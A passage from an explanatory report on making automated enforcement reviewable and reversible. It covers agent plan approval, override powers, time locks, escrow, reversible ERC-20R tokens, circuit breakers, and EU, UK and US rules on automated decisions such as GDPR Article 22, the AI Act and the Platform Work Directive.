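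Agents should ask for approval less often, and before the steps that matter. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that ask the user to approve a whole plan instead of every step. Hyrax reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. They may reject many plans because they dislike the approach rather than because they see a danger, but they are evidently reading the plans. Because an agent may depart from an approved plan, software should still block payments, deletions and other irreversible steps until the user approves them.

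Experienced Claude Code users approve fewer steps individually but interrupt the agent more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. This kind of oversight works reasonably well for programming, where people can watch a long task and restore an earlier version of a file, but it would not work for a payment that leaves the account in a second.

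### Overriding a whole system

Reviewers and users mostly judge one action at a time. *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (Mushkani, 2025) instead proposes a power to override the automated systems that run a city's electricity, heating and traffic lights. An engineer could pause a system for up to four hours in an emergency. A city official could pause it for up to 72 hours if it was treating some residents unfairly, and a civic board that includes residents could do so for up to 30 days. In each case the system would switch to a fallback that the city had already tested.

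Mushkani simulated three examples. In a power shortage, the original program cut supply to customers with medical or accessibility needs 5.61 times as much as supply to everyone else, as a share of demand. The fallback reduced the ratio to 0.69 without increasing the total amount cut. In a community centre, an override kept the heating on for older people in the evening, which avoided two uncomfortable hours and used 77 kilowatt-hours (about 1%) more energy. At traffic lights, the median wait for pedestrians fell from 90.4 to 55.9 seconds, while the average delay for vehicles rose by six seconds to 54.2 seconds.

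These numbers show that the fallbacks can be added with little loss, at least on synthetic data. They don't show that people would use the power well, because the simulated overrides followed preset triggers. No official had to notice a problem, weigh a complaint or resist pressure to leave the system running. The original programs' goals also neglected the people the fallbacks were designed to protect, so a large improvement is unsurprising.

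The proposal's most useful idea for enforcement is the tested fallback. An official will hesitate to stop a fraud system if nobody knows what happens to the day's payments when it stops. HMRC's fallback could have been to keep paying families during its checks.

### When overrides add mistakes

If a system is more accurate than the people who check it, letting them overrule it can make decisions worse. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* examined 1,300 assessments by clinicians who gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then made a final decision. In 499 cases, the clinician's first diagnosis differed from the AI's. Their final diagnosis was right 95.9% of the time when they accepted the AI's recommendation and 31.7% of the time when they rejected it.

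The rejected cases may have been harder, so we can't tell from the second figure how well the AI would have done on them. But the AI's support was clearly valuable overall, since clinicians corrected 384 mistakes after seeing its advice and abandoned 46 correct diagnoses. In 33 of those 46 cases, the AI had agreed with the correct diagnosis, so automation bias can't have caused the change.

Evidence from criminal justice is similar. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes an experiment in which people who saw an algorithm's recommendations made better predictions than people who didn't, but worse ones than the algorithm alone. Judges often override such recommendations, and in one study of sentencing their departures varied with age, employment and race. Some judges, however, did better than the algorithm, apparently because they made good use of additional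 information.

This suggests that organisations should check whether each reviewer's overrides are right, and encourage overrides mainly when the reviewer knows something the software doesn't. For example, a hospital letter is a better reason to cancel a penalty for a missed deadline than a vague feeling about the claimant, which isn't a good reason. It also matters whether reviewers can add penalties or only cancel them. A reviewer who can only cancel penalties may let some violators go, but cannot penalise an innocent person whom the software had cleared.

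Accuracy is only one reason to involve a person. Somebody also has to be able to explain a penalty, correct it and answer for the damage if it was wrong, though this doesn't require a person to decide every case again. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, argue that every consequential action by an agent should be traceable to a person, within the limits of what that person delegated, and open to challenge afterwards. A very accurate agent could still fail to meet all three requirements.

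The person accountable for enforcement should be whoever chose the software, set its threshold and decided how many reviewers to hire. Holding a reviewer with 50 seconds per case responsible would produce the false accountability that Green describes. If Meta's AI does make fewer mistakes than its staff, that is a good reason to let the AI make more of the first decisions. The people it still bans by mistake need someone at Meta with the power to review their evidence and restore their accounts.

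## Building delay and undo into enforcement

Someone with the power to restore an account can do so only if the account still exists. Engineers largely determine this in advance, when they decide how long to delay a penalty and what the system keeps after applying it.

### Time locks

A time lock puts a fixed wait between a decision and its execution. The system publishes the pending action, and anyone with the right to object can cancel it before the wait ends.

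*ERC-20R and ERC-721R* (Wang, Wang and Boneh, 2022) recounts how the JUNO blockchain approved a $36 million transfer to a mistyped address in May 2022. If the transfer had been held for a week with the address visible, somebody might have spotted the mistake. Time locks can also protect a wallet if a backup key is stolen. The directory entry for awesome.facts.dev's *recoverable-wallet* describes an Ethereum wallet that backup keys can take over only after a delay, which gives an owner who still has the main key some time to respond.

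A time lock fails if an attacker can skip it. Reversecoin, a blockchain from 2015, gave each account an offline pair of keys that could reverse a pending payment or confirm it immediately. A thief could skip the delay by stealing the confirmation key or tricking the owner into using it. A time lock also fails if nobody is watching. The DAO's waiting period helped because thousands of investors knew about the theft, but Michigan's ten-day deadline did not help people who never saw the questionnaire.

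### Milder penalties and quarantine

*The Law and Legality of Smart Contracts* treats starter interrupters as an early kind of smart contract. A lender installs the device in a borrower's car and can disable the car remotely if the borrower breaches the loan agreement. A cautious lender could send a warning after a missed payment, then limit the car to a few starts a day, and disable it only if the borrower still hasn't paid or replied. A borrower who had in fact paid would have two chances to prove it before the lender disabled the car.

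Graduated penalties don't help if every step relies on the same mistake. If the lender credited the payment to the wrong customer, its software will find the payment missing each time it checks. Somebody has to look for new evidence between the steps. Even a penalty that the lender can lift in a second may do permanent harm, for example if the borrower needs to drive to a hospital that night.

Quarantine keeps material intact but out of use, as a spam folder does with email. A platform can hide a post from everyone except its author, keep the replies and settings, and record which rule it applied. It then only has to change a marker to restore the post. Restoring a post doesn't recover the audience it would have had while it was hidden, so an announcement of a Saturday protest is of little use if it reappears on Sunday. Quarantined material can also be deleted before anyone reviews it, since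 spam folders commonly delete messages after 30 days whether or not anybody has looked at them.

### Escrow

Escrow holds disputed money so that neither side can spend it until they agree or an arbiter decides. Circle's *Refund Protocol* (2025) describes a smart contract that does this for stablecoin payments. A customer who buys hiking boots pays the contract, which records the seller, the amount and an address for refunds. If the boots arrive worn, the seller can refund the customer, and if the seller refuses, the arbiter can order the refund. If neither issues a refund before a fixed period ends, the seller can withdraw the money without anyone's permission. The arbiter can't send the money to anyone other than the customer or the seller, so a dishonest arbiter has far less power than Drift's security council had.

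The arbiter still has some power, since it could buy boots under another name, keep them and approve its own refund. The customer also has to name a refund address when paying, which is difficult for someone who pays through an exchange. The seller has to wait for the money or pay the arbiter a fee to release it early.

An earlier design by a developer named Eigenmann had no arbiter and let the sender recall a payment at any time within 30 days. A customer could receive a service and take the money back on day 28. Without someone to judge the reason for a refund, escrow only moves the power to cheat from the seller to the buyer.

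An agency could likewise hold disputed repayments in a separate account instead of spending them. That would guarantee a refund if the claimant wins, but it would not help a claimant who needs the money for rent during the dispute.

### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker stops a whole process when a measurement crosses a limit, as when stock exchanges halt trading after a steep fall in prices. Ecosyste.ms' *DeReg* (2022) lists a small open-source project that offered a circuit breaker for Ethereum, based on delaying transfer settlement.

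HMRC could have set its child benefit checks to pause new suspensions once 10% of open cases had prompted a call from the claimant. More than half of the families would then have kept their payments at least until someone had looked into the calls.

Whether a limit on bans catches a fault depends on which bans it counts. Discord's bug would not have tripped a limit on total bans, but it would almost immediately have tripped a limit on bans of accounts that reviewers had cleared.

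Attackers can also trip a circuit breaker deliberately. If a platform pauses all bans after 100,000 in an hour, spammers can get 100,000 disposable accounts banned and then spam from other accounts during the pause. To limit this, the platform could pause bans only on established accounts and keep banning new ones.

### Records that can restore an earlier state

Suppose a platform discovers on Friday that an update has wrongly banned 5,000 people since Monday. Loading Monday's backup would restore their accounts, but it would also erase four days of everyone else's messages. If the platform has logged each ban with the account's previous state and the version of the rule that triggered it, it can reverse those 5,000 bans and leave everything else alone.

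*Recoverable Wrapper Tokens* (Wang, Tierney and Liao, 2023) describes a blockchain network called Firewall that takes a bolder approach. For a limited time after a hack, its governing body could insert a pause into the ledger's history just before the hack, so that the affected contract would have rejected the thief's instructions. This would presumably also undo honest customers' transactions with the same contract after that point.

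An organisation can use a log to restore only what it controls. It can put back a shop's page and followers, but it can't bring back the customers who went elsewhere.

### Contract law as a set of functions

Somebody must have the right to use all these tools. Contract law has detailed rules about who may end or change an agreement, and Marino and Juels (2016), in *Setting Standards for Altering and Undoing Smart Contracts*, tried to translate them into code. They started from the fact that a court can cancel an ordinary contract by refusing to enforce it from then on. A smart contract runs without the court's help, so it keeps paying unless somebody can stop the program.

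They translated six legal tools:

| Tool | Who can use it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Termination by right | A party to whom the contract gives this right | Ends the contract |
| Rescission by agreement | All parties together | Ends the contract |
| Rescission by court | A court, for example after fraud | Ends the contract |
| Modification by right | A party to whom the contract gives this right | Changes some terms |
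| Modification by agreement | All parties together | Changes some terms |
| Reformation | A court, for example after a drafting error | Changes some terms |

Ending a contract must stop all automatic performance, and changing a term must switch off the old version as the new one starts. Only the listed person or body may trigger the change. The program must pay for work already done. If a contract lets one party terminate or modify it on certain conditions, such as paying a fee, the program must check that the party has met them.

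A publisher might put 1,000 coins into a smart contract to pay a translator for ten chapters. If the two agree to stop after four, the contract should pay the translator 400 coins, return 600 to the publisher and do nothing more.

Marino and Juels wrote sample code for Ethereum. One version uses the "selfdestruct" command, which sends out the contract's remaining money and deletes its code. Another adds a switch that every function checks before it runs, so turning it off disables them all. To change a price, the parties can update a stored number. For more complicated terms, the main contract can store the address of a second contract that contains them, and the parties can change the terms by replacing that address with another contract's.

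The sample code is only a sketch, but it shows that a function for undoing mistakes can contain mistakes of its own. It lets a court cancel the contract only after the parties have agreed on the payment for finished work, so the publisher could block the court by withholding its approval. It pays the translator 400 coins and then sends the translator the other 600 as well. It also lets anyone call the function that names the parties and the court, so a stranger could take all the roles and empty the contract. Parity's wallet library had a similar flaw the following year.

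In March 2024 Ethereum changed selfdestruct so that it still sends out a contract's money but usually leaves the code in place. Developers commonly use the other techniques. Arbitrum's council relied on replaceable code for its freezes, and EU lawmakers wrote a stop function into the Data Act. Giving a court its own key has been less common. In the disputes over stolen ether, judges instead gave orders to companies that controlled the software or the funds.

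*Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) describes an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde that tried to tip someone $100 in cryptocurrency but sent tokens worth $450,000. Marino and Juels ask researchers to explore spending limits, human signatures, reversible transactions and kill switches. A spending limit, the simplest of these, would have stopped the payment.

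### A theft under the Stanford proposal

The parties to a contract can choose an arbiter in advance, but a theft victim has no contract with the thief. *ERC-20R and ERC-721R*, a paper by three Stanford researchers, proposes building arbitration into the token itself. ERC-20 is Ethereum's standard for interchangeable tokens, and ERC-721 is its standard for unique ones (NFTs), such as digital artworks. In the reversible versions, a transfer stays open to dispute for a set window, perhaps four days. Holders can spend recently received tokens during that time, but the token's smart contract tracks them separately from older ones.

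Suppose a thief takes 100 tokens from Leila. She asks a governance contract to freeze them, submitting the transaction's number, a link to her evidence and a deposit. The contract randomly picks a panel of judges, perhaps 12, from a large pool, and they decide within a day or two whether to freeze the tokens. If they refuse, Leila loses her deposit. The token contract accepts a freeze only within the four-day window after the transfer, so if the judges take two days, Leila has only two days to notice the theft and send her request.

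By then the thief has sent 30 tokens to an accomplice and spent another 50 on a laptop. The laptop shop has paid 35 of those 50 to its supplier. The contract freezes whatever it can in the thief's account and passes the shortfall on to the accounts the thief paid, starting with the latest payment. It then repeats this for each of those accounts.

| Account | Share of the theft assigned to it | Recent tokens left | Frozen | Passed on |
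|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thief | 100 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| Shop | 50 | 15 | 15 | 35 |
| Supplier | 35 | 35 | 35 | 0 |
| Accomplice | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |

The frozen amounts add up to 100. The whole calculation runs as one transaction, so nobody can move tokens while it is under way.

The same judges then hear both sides, which may take weeks or months. If they rule for Leila, the contract sends her the 100 frozen tokens. If they rule against her, it lifts the freezes, and her deposit can compensate the other side. The researchers left appeals for future work.

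The shop and its supplier did nothing wrong, but together they lose 50 tokens, and the thief keeps the laptop. Tracing can also be arbitrary. If a café has 10 tokens of its own, receives 10 stolen ones, and pays 10 to a baker and then 10 to a florist, the contract freezes only the florist's 10. The researchers concede that this may seem unfair, but argue that nobody can tell which tokens were stolen. Splitting the loss evenly could also leave part of the stolen amount unfrozen.

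Tracing an NFT is simpler because nobody can divide it. The contract freezes it in the current holder's account and returns it if the victim wins. A buyer who paid the thief in good faith loses the NFT, which the researchers say is consistent with the law in many countries.

### From a standard to a wrapper

The Stanford researchers called reversibility "viral" because they expected that once a few important tokens were reversible, others would follow to avoid delays in trading. Two people swapping reversible tokens could settle immediately, since each could dispute the trade if the other's tokens turned out to be stolen. Someone selling ordinary tokens for reversible ones would make the buyer wait until the dispute window had closed.

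By late 2023, Wang, Wang and colleagues were less optimistic. In *R-Pool and Settlement Markets for Recoverable ERC-20R Tokens* (2023), they thought that many exchanges and lending platforms would refuse tokens that somebody could still take back. They now presented ERC-20R as an optional wrapper. Users would lock ordinary tokens in a contract and receive tokens whose transfers could be reversed for about 24 hours.

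Circle's *Decentralized Insurance “R-Pools” for Recoverable Wrapper Tokens* (2023) proposed, as a "thought experiment", a pool that would buy tokens at a discount from recipients who couldn't wait. If independent raters put the risk of a reversal at 2%, 100 recent tokens would sell for 98 ordinary ones, or fewer if the pool was running low. The pool's investors would bear the loss if the tokens turned out to be stolen. A thief might try to get a rating just before the theft, while the account still looked clean, so any transfer into or out of the account would cancel its rating.

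A few small projects built on the Stanford design. Lossless, a company with a closely related design, lets anybody pay a fee to freeze an address for 24 hours while reviewers look at the evidence, according to its *FAQ*. In September 2025, Circle was exploring reversible transactions, according to ForkLog's *Circle Explores Reversible Transactions for USDC* (2025). But Unlock Blockchain explains that Circle's own blockchain, Arc, would add a counter-payment, like a card refund, rather than undo entries on the ledger. All parties would have to agree to the counter-payment, and a thief is unlikely to do so.

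Circle opened its Arc blockchain to the public in September 2026 (Lucy, *Circle publicly releases Arc blockchain to institutions*, 2026). Circle's president had talked about making payments reversible in cases of fraud, but the company still warns developers that "Crypto refunds are irreversible". A month after Arc's launch, PYMNTS's *Getting Money Back Could Be Stablecoins’ Next Big Selling Point* (2026) found that businesses might have no clear way to recover a stablecoin payment sent to the wrong wallet.

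Issuers of tokens that represent property or securities have chosen a more centralised approach. Ethereum's *ERC-7943*, which has reached Final status (Konnov), gives such tokens standard functions for freezing assets and forcibly transferring them to comply with the law. An issuer can act faster than 12 randomly chosen judges, but its customers have to trust it as they would a bank.

Circle's chief executive, Jeremy Allaire, has also outlined a plan to settle disputes over work by AI agents, according to EconoTimes' *Circle CEO Describes Arc Project to Settle AI-Agent Payment Disputes*. AI jurors and human arbitrators would review the work before deciding whether to release the payment. This is escrow again, and these disputes are easier to handle than theft because the money hasn't moved yet.

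### Who pays for the delay

Reversible payments make recipients wait. A café that takes 1,000 tokens a day under a four-day window always has about 4,000 tokens that somebody might reclaim. A 24-hour window would reduce that to 1,000, but victims would have much less time to notice a theft and persuade the judges. The café also has to answer false claims from customers trying to avoid paying, although the risk of losing a deposit should discourage most of them.

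Judges are another weakness. Forkast reports that critics worry panel members could collude. The Stanford design picks judges at random, pays them the same whichever way they vote and keeps their names secret until they have voted, so a thief wouldn't know whom to bribe. The thief could still corrupt part of the pool in advance. If a tenth of a very large pool is corrupt and a majority of 12 decides, only about one panel in 20,000 has a corrupt majority. If three-tenths are corrupt, it is about one in 26. Random selection therefore protects well against a few bad judges, but not if attackers can cheaply join the pool in large numbers.

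The researchers also suggest combining the judges' votes with a program's risk score. If the score indicated a likely theft, more judges would have to vote to reject a reversal. That would speed up clear cases, but an innocent holder whose transactions resembled laundering would have to convince extra judges because of a score that might be wrong.

Delay can also help wrongdoers. If a scam account takes $500 an hour from its victims, a 24-hour time lock on restricting it costs them $12,000. Hiding the account immediately stops the losses, even if the platform waits nine months to delete it. When harm happens quickly, the platform should take a reversible step at once and delay only the permanent one.

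### One account, from restriction to deletion

These tools fit together in an AI moderation system. Suppose a model flags a bakery's established social media account for fraud. The platform could handle it like this:

| Time | What happens | How the platform can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes after the flag | Software hides the suspicious post, blocks new posts and payments, and tells the owner why | Lift the restrictions |
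| Within 24 hours | A person confirms the restrictions, or they lapse | Lift the restrictions |
| Next 30 days | The account is read-only while staff investigate | Return full access |
| After a confirmed violation | The platform hides the account but keeps its data for at least nine months | Restore the logged state |
| End of the retention period | The platform gives 30 days' notice of deletion | Cancel the deletion |
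| After the notice | A person approves the deletion and software erases the data | Impossible |

The nine months match the time that European users may need to complain to the platform and then to an outside body. The countdown should stop while an appeal is open. Before erasing anything, the deletion program should check that no appeal is pending, that a person has approved the deletion, and that the platform hasn't since withdrawn the rule or model version behind the ban. If any check fails, the program should keep the data. These checks should be built into the program because a written policy wouldn't stop a bug like Discord's.

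While the account is read-only or hidden, the owner should be able to download family photographs and customer lists. The platform can put disputed advertising income in escrow instead of keeping it, and temporarily limit the owner's other accounts instead of banning them too. A circuit breaker can pause new bans on established accounts if reviewers start rejecting an unusual share of the model's flags.

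Some cases require fast action. The platform should hide suspected child abuse images immediately, store them where only authorised staff can see them and leave them out of any download. For a credible threat, it may have to suspend the whole account within minutes. Neither case requires the platform to erase the evidence quickly, and investigators may need that evidence later.

The owner may prefer to give up the appeal and have the data deleted early. The platform should agree unless an investigation requires the data, but it should first confirm the owner's identity and impose a short time lock. Otherwise a thief who had taken over the account could have the bakery's records deleted.

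## What the law already requires

No law requires all the safeguards in the bakery example. European and American rules mostly let people ask for human review after an automated decision has taken effect. Lawmakers have changed or postponed several of these rules in the past year and may soon rewrite others.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

Since May 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has given people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. Refusing a loan counts, and so does closing the account a driver uses to earn a living, but deleting one comment probably doesn't.

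The article makes exceptions for automated decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, that EU or national law authorises, or to which the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards, but the GDPR doesn't require these to include human review. This matters to benefit claimants because agencies usually act under a statute.

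Organisations can also avoid Article 22 by involving staff, since the decision is then no longer "solely" automated, but the staff must play a real part in it. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on a case involving drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. Uber said its employees had reviewed the cases, but the court was not convinced that their role was more than symbolic.

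### When a score counts as the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells banks a score that estimates how likely a person is to repay a loan. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that the bank, not SCHUFA, had made the decision to refuse her.

The EU's Court of Justice rejected this argument on 7 December 2023 (case C-634/21). It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. If only the bank's step had counted as the decision, the woman would have had no effective right to an explanation, since the bank didn't know how SCHUFA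 had calculated the score and SCHUFA would not have had to explain it.

The court also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not the person invokes it. A company therefore can't automate significant decisions and wait for somebody to object.

For enforcement, the ruling means that a fraud-detection vendor may be making the decision if a bank closes nearly every account the vendor flags. The court didn't say how closely a bank has to follow the vendor's score for this to apply. A bank that departs from the score in one case out of ten might argue that its staff are deciding, and a national court would have to look at how the staff work.

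In February 2025 the same court ruled in the case of a customer whom a mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough.

### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The part on AI is now law, but the part on data, which would amend Article 22, is not.

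The Commission's draft would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which organisations may make them. It would also let a company rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. Customers can currently argue that automation isn't "necessary" when a clerk could do the same job. The Commission wants more legal certainty, and business groups have asked lawmakers to keep the change.

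EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the proposal would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's chambers of labour in Brussels, also opposes making automated decisions easier. The new opening words may matter less than these critics fear, because the three conditions are the same as today's exceptions. The contract clause is the bigger change, because a company could automate almost any decision that its contract requires, even one its staff could easily make.

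Member states removed the change to Article 22 from their first compromise, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. The Council of the EU (2026), where national governments negotiate, took up the change again in a later text in June. That text appears to restore the language of a right but keep the contract clause. The European Parliament's draft report from the same month largely preserves the existing safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

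Governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Parliament should settle its own in February, according to Rudl (2026) in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, and only then can the two sides negotiate. Until they agree on a final text, the present rules remain fully in force, as the law firm NautaDutilh notes in *The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

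### The AI Act's oversight duties

The GDPR regulates decisions about people, while the EU's AI Act regulates the systems that help make those decisions. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including those used in hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them. As Bauer summarises it, the overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign this oversight to trained staff with the necessary authority.

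Neither article generally requires a person to approve each decision. The main exception is for systems that identify people from biometric data, such as a face in a crowd. Two people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, though there are exceptions for policing and border control.

According to Bauer, the Commission's draft guidelines keep a system in the high-risk class if the person added to review its output cannot actually overturn it. This will be hard to enforce, because an inspector can easily check whether a company trained its reviewers, but not whether they would notice a mistake.

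Article 86 gives people affected by a high-risk system's output a right to a clear explanation of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements, but no right to have anyone reconsider the decision.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The AI part of the omnibus, in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems. The postponement covers AI in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives the aims as reducing the regulatory burden and dealing with "acknowledged implementation challenges". One challenge was the delay to the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow. Article 86 is outside the chapter on high-risk duties, but it depends on that chapter's definition of a high-risk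 system, so it is doubtful that anyone can use it before the end of 2027.

Even then, the AI Act will not cover many of the failures described so far. Its list of high-risk uses omits social media moderation, and the entry on credit scoring expressly excludes the detection of financial fraud. The list includes public benefits, but the Act's definition of AI does not cover software that only follows rules written by people. A European scheme like Robodebt could therefore average annual earnings over 26 fortnights without breaching Article 14.

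### Closing a courier's account

The Platform Work Directive has the strongest rule on penalties. It covers people who find work through apps. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) puts their number in the EU at about 43 million. Article 10 requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, or any other decision that does equivalent harm. The platform must also employ enough trained people to oversee its systems and may not punish them for overriding an automated decision.

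Article 11 also requires the platform to give written reasons no later than the day a suspension or termination takes effect. The worker can then ask for a review, and the platform has two weeks to reply. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, pay compensation. It must also take steps to prevent similar decisions, which can include changing the software or switching it off. The department that ran Robodebt had no such duty when it repeatedly lost cases at the tribunal.

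The weakness of Article 10 is that it doesn't say how much the human must do. A moderator who approves 500 suspensions a day still counts as a human being taking decisions. The rules on training and authority help, but a worker would have to find out how the platform reached the decision before challenging it.

Platforms mainly opposed a different part of the directive, which makes it easier for workers to claim employee status. They said this would reduce jobs and flexibility. The human-decision rule also burdens platforms, because somebody who can suspend a driver must be on duty even at three in the morning in case a passenger reports an assault. That seems reasonable to ask of a company that sends drivers out at that hour.

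Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. All but four missed the deadline (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*). Simet and Bacciarelli had counted Italy, Slovakia and Estonia the day before, and the fourth appears to be Lithuania (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). The Commission, which can ask the Court of Justice to fine the others, urged them to act "swiftly, fully and effectively" (The Brussels Times, 2026, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*).

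A directive that a country hasn't implemented generally can't be enforced against a private company, so until France and Germany implement this one, a courier in Paris or Berlin has to rely on Article 22 of the GDPR and ordinary contract or employment law.

### A stop function for some smart contracts

Article 36 of the EU's Data Act has applied since 12 September 2025. It requires certain smart contracts to have a way to stop or interrupt their operation, partly to prevent further accidental transactions. Vendors must also control who can use this mechanism, and must keep the contract's code and records if it has to be shut down, so somebody can audit what it did.

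The article covers only smart contracts that carry out agreements to share data, such as one that releases a car's sensor readings to a repair shop in return for payment. It would not have applied to The DAO or to Parity's wallets. The blockchain industry nevertheless feared that the rules could make most smart contracts unlawful, according to CoinDesk's *EU's Data Act Final Draft Still Contains Controversial Smart Contract Kill Switch* (2023). The fear was reasonable for contracts that nobody can edit, since nobody can add a stop function to them, but many other contracts already had administrators who could pause them.

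Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus proposal* explains that the Commission has proposed repealing these requirements. The repeal is in the unfinished part of the omnibus, so Article 36 still applied in early December 2026. Article 36's main omission is that it doesn't require anyone to use the stop function when something goes wrong, or to return what the contract has already transferred.

### Britain's change of approach

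Britain kept its own version of Article 22 after leaving the EU, and it still applied when HMRC stopped child benefit payments in the autumn of 2025. HMRC insisted that staff had decided each suspension. This mattered legally because, if the suspensions had in substance followed automatically from the travel match, HMRC would have needed one of the article's three exceptions.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced this rule with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, which took effect on 5 February 2026. An organisation may now make most significant decisions by software alone if it has an ordinary legal basis for using the data. It must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The old restrictions still largely apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

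The government argued that the old rule had discouraged useful automation because organisations couldn't tell when it was allowed. The new rule is simpler for them, but it moves the effort onto the person affected, who used to benefit from a general prohibition and now has to notice the decision and respond.

One improvement is the definition of a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement". An official who clicks "approve" without looking at anything else should not count as meaningfully involved. HMRC's temporary workers would have been a harder case, because they opened each file but had little in it to assess.

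### California, Colorado and Washington

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22. The Constitution requires public agencies to provide due process, and *Mathews v. Eldridge* sets the test for how much process is due, but private companies are mostly subject to state law.

In September 2025, California's privacy regulator finalised rules on automated decisions about finance, housing, education, work and health care. The rules came into force on 1 January 2026, but companies already automating such decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. A company must tell people before it uses an automated system. It must also let them opt out, unless it offers an appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision.

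California's rules apply when software replaces or substantially replaces a human decision. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, consider it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. This is one of the clearest legal definitions of a human reviewer so far. An earlier draft would have covered many systems that only assist people, but the regulator narrowed it after business groups and Governor Gavin Newsom warned of the cost.

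The owner of the Santa Barbara gym could not have used these rules to recover the gym's Instagram account, because social media is not on the list. The rules also don't bind government agencies, and they exempt much of the data banks hold because a federal privacy law covers it.

In 2024 Colorado passed an AI law that would have required companies to guard against discrimination and to let people appeal adverse decisions, with human review where technically feasible. Governor Jared Polis signed it "with reservations" because he worried that it would hold back innovation. The legislature postponed it to June 2026 and then, in May 2026, replaced it with a narrower law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. People who receive an adverse decision will be entitled to an explanation, a chance to correct wrong data and, as far as is commercially reasonable, human review. That qualification could weaken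 the right to human review where it is most needed, because a company that makes a million decisions a year can argue most strongly that reviewing them is too expensive.

The White House opposes much state regulation of AI, arguing that fifty sets of rules would burden companies. In a December 2025 executive order, it criticised Colorado's original law and told the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court.

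In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets rules for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to test these systems, monitor them, train their operators and provide human oversight, or stop using them. They should also give people timely human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate. The 2024 guidance that the memorandum replaced also told agencies to let people opt out in favour of a human where practicable. An agency's chief AI officer can waive the requirements, and the memorandum gives nobody a right to sue.

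### The rules compared

The table leaves out the Data Act because its stop function applies to a program, not a decision about a person. It describes the AI Act, California's rules and Colorado's law as they will apply after their deadlines.

| Rule | When a human must act | Must the person ask? | Must the reviewer be able to change the result? | Is the penalty suspended meanwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
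| GDPR, Article 22 | Before, unless an exception applies | Only for a review under an exception | Implied by the right to contest | No |
| AI Act, Article 14 | While the system is in use | No | Yes | No |
| Platform Work Directive | Before, and again in a review | Only for the review | Yes | No |
| UK, Articles 22A–22D | After | Yes | Implied by the right to contest | No |
| California | After, if the company offers an appeal | Yes | Yes | Not during an appeal |
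| Colorado | After | Yes | Yes, where review is commercially reasonable | No |
| US federal memorandum | During use, and after on appeal | For the appeal | Implied by the appeal | No |

The Digital Services Act's right to complain also applies only after the decision.

The rules agree most closely in the last column. Lawmakers have a reason not to pause enforcement during a review, because a fraudster could otherwise keep an account running just by asking for one. But they have applied the same approach to people who pose no danger while they wait.

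### Losses before the review

Suppose a courier earns €80 a day, six days a week. On Monday morning an identity check fails to recognise her, and an employee of the delivery platform glances at the result and closes her account. The same day, she receives written reasons and asks for a review. The platform takes the full two weeks allowed to reply, admits the mistake and reopens the account.

The company has met every deadline in the Platform Work Directive, and she has lost €960. The directive requires compensation when a platform can't correct its decision, so the company could argue that reopening the account was enough. She can claim damages under Article 82 of the GDPR if she can show that the company breached that law. A court might treat the careless check or the inaccurate data as a breach, but bringing the claim would probably cost her more than €960.

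New rules on defective products won't help her much either. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to implement a revised Product Liability Directive, which, as Bauer notes, makes it easier to prove that a technically complex product was defective. The directive covers injury, damaged property and destroyed personal data, so it could help someone who lost family photographs to a faulty program, but it doesn't cover lost earnings on their own.

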